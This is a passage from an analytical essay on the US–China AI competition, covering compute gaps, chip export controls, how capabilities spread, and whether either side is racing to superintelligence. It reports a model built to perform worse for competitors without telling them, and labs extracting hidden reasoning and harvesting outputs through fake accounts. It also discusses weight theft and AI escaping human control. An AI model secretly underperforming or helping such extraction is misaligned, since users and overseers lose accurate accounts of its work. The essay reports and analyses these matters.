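A gap in compute can be converted into time. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's compute grows by a factor of g every year. The leader had the follower's present amount t years ago, where g^t = R, so

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

With a ratio of 14 and fivefold growth, t = 2.64 / 1.61, or about 1.6 years.

Epoch AI's November dashboard still gives fivefold yearly growth, but that figure is for the compute used to train frontier language models. The ratio of 14 compares two data centres, and the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre grows more slowly, by about 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months). At that rate, 14-fold growth takes 2.2 years. The gap in Epoch AI's historical data is close to this, at two years. The largest site passed 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Horinger reached that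 level in August 2026.

The ratio between the two countries' total AI compute is about 7 to 1. The world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and at that rate a sevenfold increase takes about 1.6 years. The gap between the two chip companies' yearly output is wider, at about 25 to 1, and the compute sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year.

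| Comparison | Ratio | Yearly growth | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, at the growth rate of training runs | 14 | 5 | 1.6 years |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, at the growth rate of the largest site | 14 | 3.3 | 2.2 years |
| United States and China, compute acquired since 2022 | 7 | 3.3 | 1.6 years |
| Nvidia and Huawei, output in 2026 | 25 | 2.5 | 3.5 years |

All of these are far longer than the lag of about three months between the best American and Chinese models. One reason is that no country puts all its compute into one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on a single training run than on a whole AI industry. Moonshot can gather enough chips to train one very good model but still have too few to run experiments or serve millions of users. American compute is also divided among rivals, and even Colossus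 2 has several users, including Anthropic and SpaceX itself.

Some Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips abroad and others use smuggled ones, so a count of Huawei's data centres understates the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute.

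The follower can also use newer methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of a every year, the formula becomes t = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(a)). With a = 3, chosen only for illustration, the lag falls from 1.6 years to one. This requires the methods to spread across the Pacific, as they do through published papers and open models. Distillation can shorten the lag further.

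### American export controls

The United States now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. President Trump announced the change in December 2025, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began considering licences case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. A million H200s would supply more compute than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

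Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Beijing wants its developers to buy domestic chips, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build AI hardware and software under its own control.

The US government introduced a rule, effective 19 November 2026, to close a gap in its older controls, which covered shipping chips to China but not renting them to Chinese companies elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

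BIS (2026) announced the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

The rule had effects within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The paper also points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

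Smuggling is harder to stop. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues think the problem has grown since, because the average price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia jumped in 2026 to a level that only AI servers would explain.

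Congress may go further. The Remote Access Security Act would write controls on rented compute into law, and the MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. In early December, lawmakers were trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill and wanted Trump's approval first, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

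### Whether the controls preserve the American lead

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's production problems. The company lacks advanced lithography and high-bandwidth memory, both of which the United States restricts. Its best chip of 2025 used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so its recent growth still depended on foreign parts. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The AI developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

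Anthropic also wants tighter controls and argues that they could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. It competes with the companies the controls would hold back.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, disagrees, and he also has a commercial interest because his company loses sales. ChinaTalk quotes him asking why China can't use four or ten times as many chips. In principle it can, since AI work divides well among many processors. But Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and because its chips are weaker, it would need to make several times as many as Nvidia to catch up.

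A better objection to the controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, during a pause in official Nvidia exports. Each developer that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips finds faults in the software, which Huawei can then fix. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. In December DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

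The controls can't be the whole cause of this, because China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips years before October 2022. H200 sales also wouldn't take much business from Huawei now, since it sells every chip it can make. They would keep more Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software, which could matter in the 2030s if Huawei has solved its supply problems by then. For the next few years, the controls probably hurt China more by limiting its supply of chips than they help it by raising demand for Huawei's chips.

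### China's draft controls on AI exports

China is also moving to restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but could still serve foreign customers through a website, an app or a programming interface.

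The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. Moonshot could therefore keep publishing its weights, but the government would have a say in which ones. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

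## How capabilities pass from one side to the other

Based on compute alone, Chinese developers should be at least a year and a half behind the frontier. They stay within months of it partly because they don't have to discover everything themselves. A capability that took an American company a year to develop can reach a Chinese one through a paper, a download, a network of fake accounts, a new employee or a thief. American developers also gain a good deal from Chinese papers and downloads.

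| Channel | What passes | Time it takes | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods | Weeks to months | Companies stop publishing |
| Open-weight models | A complete working model | Hours | Developers keep weights closed; governments ban use |
| Distillation | Selected skills | Weeks to months | Account bans and hidden reasoning |
| Movement of researchers | Know-how, including what failed | As soon as the new job starts | Visas, travel limits, trade-secret law |
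| Theft of weights | A complete working model | About a day, once inside | Network security |

### Papers and open weights

Developers can learn a method from a paper, but they still need their own data and computers to use it. Chinese developers got the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. American companies have since become much more secretive. OpenAI never explained in detail how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published its training method for R1 when it released the model.

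Many useful papers now come from China. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that a shortage of compute had pushed Chinese labs to find cheaper ways of running models. DeepSeek designed a "sparse" form of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, and Zhipu adopted it. Moonshot published a design that handles up to a million tokens at much lower cost. American labs can read these papers, and since the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, they may gain more than the inventors from a method that saves compute.

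Releasing a model's weights passes on more than publishing a paper does, because it gives other developers a working model. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers have built more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. The lead in downloads was narrow at first: researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because a company that downloads one copy and serves millions of customers with it counts only once.

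Some Silicon Valley companies use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive has said that its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast, capable and inexpensive. Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes programming software, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A few years earlier, Chinese teams built on Meta's Llama.

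*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. By October it had not banned them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a milder response, including bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

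### What a model learns from distillation

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a simple case of distillation in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) recounts this and similar projects, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

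The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one the student. For each prompt x and teacher's answer y, the developer adjusts the student's parameters to make that answer more likely, by minimising

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to L, and a token at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something else. A copier could learn more from each answer if it had the teacher's probabilities for all the alternative tokens, but American companies mostly withhold those.

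The teacher model can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A student trained this way could find answers Claude would not have written, because it learns from Claude's grades instead of imitating its text.

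DeepSeek measured the benefit of imitation on models it was free to use. In 2025 it trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning alone, and the model solved 47% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved about 73% after training on text written by R1. DeepSeek concluded that this form of imitation, called distillation, was economical and effective, but that advancing beyond the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

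Distillation is much worse at passing on everything else. A student model learns from the examples the copier collects, so it can become good at programming and remain weak in areas the copier didn't ask about. The Reuters review says that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced compute. Distillation also tends to leave out safeguards, because a copier who wants useful answers has no reason to keep the teacher's refusals in the training data. Anthropic warns that foreign labs could use the unprotected capabilities in military and surveillance systems.

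The most valuable thing to copy from a model is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Companies now hide or summarise this reasoning. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks and found that they learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries.

### The allegations

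Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says that Chinese labs get access through resellers who run thousands of accounts under false names.

| Accused developer | Period or date of report | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
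| MiniMax, of Shanghai | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the first Alibaba figure, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the second. The periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together. ThePrint reports that more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak. That is up to one request per account every 100 seconds, day and night, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

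Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude, and that some contained sensitive information from multinational companies and state-affiliated bodies, which would mean the copying also sent confidential Chinese information to San Francisco.

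Other American companies have made similar complaints. Google counted over 100,000 requests in one campaign against Gemini, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In a joint advisory in September, three US security and law enforcement agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

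The scale of the collection is clearer than its benefit to Alibaba. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, an assumed figure, Alibaba would have collected about 300 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the roughly 36 trillion tokens it used to train Qwen3 in 2025, so most of Qwen's knowledge can't have come from Claude. But 300 billion tokens is an enormous amount for the later stage of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. The Shanghai researchers had used 10,750 examples for that stage.

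### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

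The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that prominent early research on reasoning models drew on Gemini. In one such project in 2025, a team led from Stanford used 1,000 worked solutions from Gemini to turn a Qwen model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to distil it. American companies object more narrowly to copying that breaks their terms of use through fake accounts and stolen payment cards,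 which the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address.

The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan considers the distillation campaigns serious but agrees that distillation cannot fully explain the progress. Anthropic has an interest in the US government's view because it wants tighter chip controls and argues that, if distillation isn't taken into account, Chinese progress looks like proof that the controls don't work.

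### American measures against distillation

The US government has mostly warned and complained so far. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios accused China of a deliberate campaign. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Zhou found that, as of October, the US had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts sales of American technology to the companies on it.

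Prosecution would be difficult because, as LawAI explains, the owner of a trade secret must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and anyone with an account can see ordinary outputs. The case would be stronger if copiers had obtained the models' full hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active from July 2026, that manipulated the company's models to get this kind of text.

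Technical defences have had more effect. When Anthropic banned accounts early in 2026, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by 90 to 99%. One method stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. He objects that hiding the reasoning also hurts paying customers, because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

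Hiding a model's exact reasoning may not be enough to prevent copying. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that most tests of a defence stop too early, because a real copier would go on to train the student model with reinforcement learning. When they added this step, simple attacks with easily obtained data improved reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden text. The student starts from an approximate copy of the reasoning, and reinforcement learning makes up the difference.

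Even so, the defences seem to be hurting at least one company. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a story carried by The Business Times. The launch could slip into 2027 as the new limits on rented chips take effect. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing, smaller model.

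### Researchers

Experienced researchers know which experiments failed, information that papers rarely report and distillation does not reveal. Yao Shunyu, who worked on AI agents at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese internet company Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a lab there can protect its documents but has little power to keep people from leaving.

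Historically, the United States has gained most from the movement of researchers between the two countries. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But China depends less than it used to on researchers returning from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. Beijing also wants to keep its researchers in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

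### Theft of weights and secrets

A thief who copied a model's weights would get all its abilities at once and could remove its safeguards with further training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer in about 22 hours. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. With a limit of one megabit per second, the transfer would take about three months, giving the security team that long to notice it.

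No public case shows a Chinese developer running stolen weights from an American frontier model, but prosecutors have proved the theft of other secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while he was setting up a company in China. Documents like these help a rival build future models, whereas stolen weights become outdated as newer models are released. A developer that stole weights would also need enough chips to run the model for many users.

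### Whether a copier can overtake

A developer that only copies cannot lead for long, because it has to wait for the teacher model's release, collect its answers, and train on them. If collecting and training take three months, and the American lab had already used the model privately for four months before release, the copier finishes seven months behind. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on their own method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

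Chinese labs can also improve on what they copy. They can take programming skill from Claude and mathematical skill from GPT, and according to the American advisory, they try to distil the best features of each model. Wherever a computer can check the teacher's answers, they can discard the wrong ones, so that the student learns from better work than the teacher's average. They can then add reinforcement learning and methods of their own. A student could surpass its teacher this way, first in fields such as programming, where answers are easy to check. To stay ahead, Chinese labs would need to find new methods faster than the Americans, and China lacks the compute to test them.

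If American labs stopped releasing their best models, distillation of those models would end. A lab that relied entirely on copying would fall another month behind every month. Chinese labs would lose less, because they would still have papers, new recruits and their own research, but they would probably fall further behind too. The whole industry would have to stop releasing its best models, since a copier needs only one good model to learn from, and each company would give up revenue that pays for its chips. A company that sold a new model while its rivals withheld theirs would win their customers.

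In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Less than eight months later, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched the later Mythos 5 in the British institute's tests, so restricting access did not keep Chinese models from reaching that level, at least in hacking. Anthropic also announced in June that Fable 5 would work less well for people using it to build competing models, without telling them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

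Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro eleven days after Anthropic announced its new defences, so Moonshot had probably done most of the training before the defences took full effect. Chinese models released in 2027 will give a better idea of how much their developers relied on copying. If American labs withheld their best models altogether, outsiders would find it harder to tell how large the American lead was, and there would be more reason to steal the weights.

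## Whether both countries are racing to superintelligence

A Chinese developer that stays three months behind the frontier could be racing to superintelligence or just selling good software, and the lag alone doesn't show which. A race in the strict sense also requires fear that the rival will get there first. Outsiders can't observe a government's fear directly, but they can check whether the government acts on it.

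### What racing would look like

The American atomic bomb project of the 1940s is the usual example of a state racing to build a technology, and it suggests five signs of such a race.

| Test | What a state racing to superintelligence would do | What the United States did in the 1940s |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Name superintelligence as its goal and the rival as the reason to hurry | Acted on Albert Einstein's warning about German work on uranium |
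| Spending | Pay for the work itself, without expecting a profit | Spent about $2 billion |
| Central direction | Pool scarce people and materials in one programme | Put the whole project under one general |
| Secrecy | Hide its methods and results | Kept research on nuclear fission out of the journals |
| Tolerance of risk | Accept dangers it would normally refuse | Started the first reactor under a sports stand in Chicago |

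Secrecy can be evidence of what a country is developing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb. Stated aims are weaker evidence, since politicians often announce races and a government with a secret programme would deny having one.

### The American government's aims

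The Trump administration says openly that it is racing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", has more than 90 measures, such as removing regulations, building data centres faster and exporting American AI to allies. The plan's opening claim, quoted in Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), is that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could build the largest ecosystem with very good ordinary AI if most of the world used it, so the plan does not clearly commit the government to a race to superintelligence.

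Vice President JD Vance came closer to the strict meaning when he worried that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Trump took a similar line in September 2026, when he played down calls from AI companies for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. But Trump has also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). He clearly wants to lead in AI, but it's less clear that he wants a superintelligence.

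His administration has also done things a racing state would avoid. In December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They also mention that the Department of Government Efficiency, set up to cut federal spending, tried in early 2025 to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of the government's AI staff.

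Selling Nvidia's chips to Chinese developers makes some sense if the aim is to have the largest ecosystem, because it keeps those developers dependent on American hardware and software. It makes very little sense if the government expects superintelligence within a few years and fears that China will build it first. The limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, which took effect in November 2026, better suit the aim of reaching superintelligence before China, so American policy does not follow either aim consistently.

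### American companies and the China argument

Executives and lobbyists have used China mainly as an argument against regulation. Arbel and Tokson report that when Congress considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the leader of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". Advertisements for the moratorium warned against letting China get the upper hand. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Companies like Meta would gain from looser rules at home and obstacles for foreign competitors whether or not China was racing, so their statements are poor evidence that it is.

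The rival that staff at American AI companies fear is often another American company. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. According to *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (南风窗), he said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had become locked into a race to be first, because other labs might not act responsibly. This is a race in the strict sense, and it could continue even if every Chinese lab closed.

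Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him, and Altman said he could pause training if necessary. They would be less likely to support slowing down if they expected China to win as soon as their companies did so. But they can support a slower pace without giving anything up until their companies slow down.

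### The Chinese government's aims

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", focuses on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education, science and government services. He described China as running several races at once to make models more efficient, get more people using them, and put AI into physical machines.

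The Chinese government has made robotics a priority in its latest Five-Year Plan and a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Xi Jinping usually mentions development and control together. He told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he recommended that other countries develop AI openly and innovatively, stay aware of risk so that AI remains controllable, respect other civilisations, and improve global governance. None of these four recommendations is about reaching AGI. However, a leader who wanted to dominate the world with AI would be unlikely to say so at an international conference.

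China's government does not want to slow down either. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) describes its position this way: if Americans are worried about their own AI breaking free, they are welcome to slow down. He compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner.

### Chinese companies' aims

Some Chinese companies have much bigger ambitions than their government admits to. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and only the first step towards superintelligence. But he was also announcing higher spending on data centres, and Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to make big promises to investors.

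In 2026 Chinese developers were also talking openly about recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, called it a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, while Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement "a very plain idea". Another 35 Chinese researchers have divided the path to AI that can build its own successors into five levels (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026).

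American companies want the same thing. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic, which says its Mythos model is getting closer to recursive self-improvement. Three months later, Rapley wrote that no such breakthrough looked imminent in China.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they are convinced that AI will match people but have not absorbed the idea of a machine far more capable than people. Wu's speech is an obvious exception. If the impression is right about the others, they may want self-improving AI mostly as a cheaper way to do research. An American company watching them would find it hard to tell whether that was their aim or whether they were trying to reach superintelligence.

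### Spending, direction and secrecy

The spending figures are better evidence of a race among companies than of one between states. The largest American companies far outspend Alibaba, but they are investing their own and borrowed money in the hope of a profit.

The American government directs little of this work. A congressional commission has proposed an AGI "Manhattan Project", which would change that. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pushed leading AI companies to discuss a smaller step, putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle that the government chooses. That would give the government a stake in the companies but not control of their research.

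Not all of Washington's advisers recommend developing superintelligence as fast as possible. In September 2026, RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published a strategy for keeping an American advantage on the way to superintelligence. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the strategy recommends spending money now to keep options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. These options include technology for verifying possible international agreements.

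China's government directs the chip industry much more firmly than it directs AI development. Chan calls the country's effort to make its own chips "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. But the AI chips China already has are spread among competing companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. A government racing to superintelligence would be more likely to pool them.

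The United States offered H200 chips to China, its rival, yet Beijing has encouraged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips instead. Neither decision makes sense in a short race to superintelligence, in which China would want every foreign chip it could get. China's decision does fit a longer contest, in which independence from American suppliers is worth more than a year or two of faster progress.

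Rendall and colleagues see much less secrecy in AI development than in the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek publishes its training methods, and Moonshot publishes model weights that anyone can download, including the Pentagon. American companies keep more to themselves, although partly to protect sales and stay ahead of one another.

Outsiders can't rule out a secret Chinese programme, but it would need a large share of China's chips and a very large power supply, which could make it easier to detect. Epoch AI was able to study Huawei's biggest data centre from its cooling units. The export controls that China drafted in October 2026 could let the government block the release of some model weights. If Moonshot and DeepSeek suddenly stopped publishing their best work, foreign governments would have a warning like the one the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942, when research on nuclear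 fission disappeared from Western journals.

### Tolerance of risk

American officials have openly accepted risk. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to put AI into various systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system's goals don't match those of the people in charge of it. The Action Plan is more cautious, since it also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

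The companies accept a lot of risk too. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to give AI systems as much of their research as possible over the next two years, until people's main job is to read the results. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years at more than 10%. Altman has called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable.

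On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (青原) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

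The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after mentions of fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control at all times, but also wants to leave industry room to experiment, and does not propose slowing down. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, of imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and recommends that rival countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

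jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the sentence in a digest eleven days later, so it was not a slip. The sentence also resembles other official language. Beijing's AI safety framework includes a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The Straits Times reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that policymakers have prepared for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about.

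But Chinese officials disagree about this. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that in September China rejected Silicon Valley's talk of extinction as "fearmongering" and was more immediately worried that people would use AI to tear society apart.

The essay is good evidence that the Party takes the danger of an intelligence explosion seriously, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it thought the United States was about to set one off. A government that thinks an intelligence explosion could kill everyone has a good reason not to race towards one, but Amodei and Altman had the same reason and their companies went on building more capable models.

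### Whether the race is an American invention

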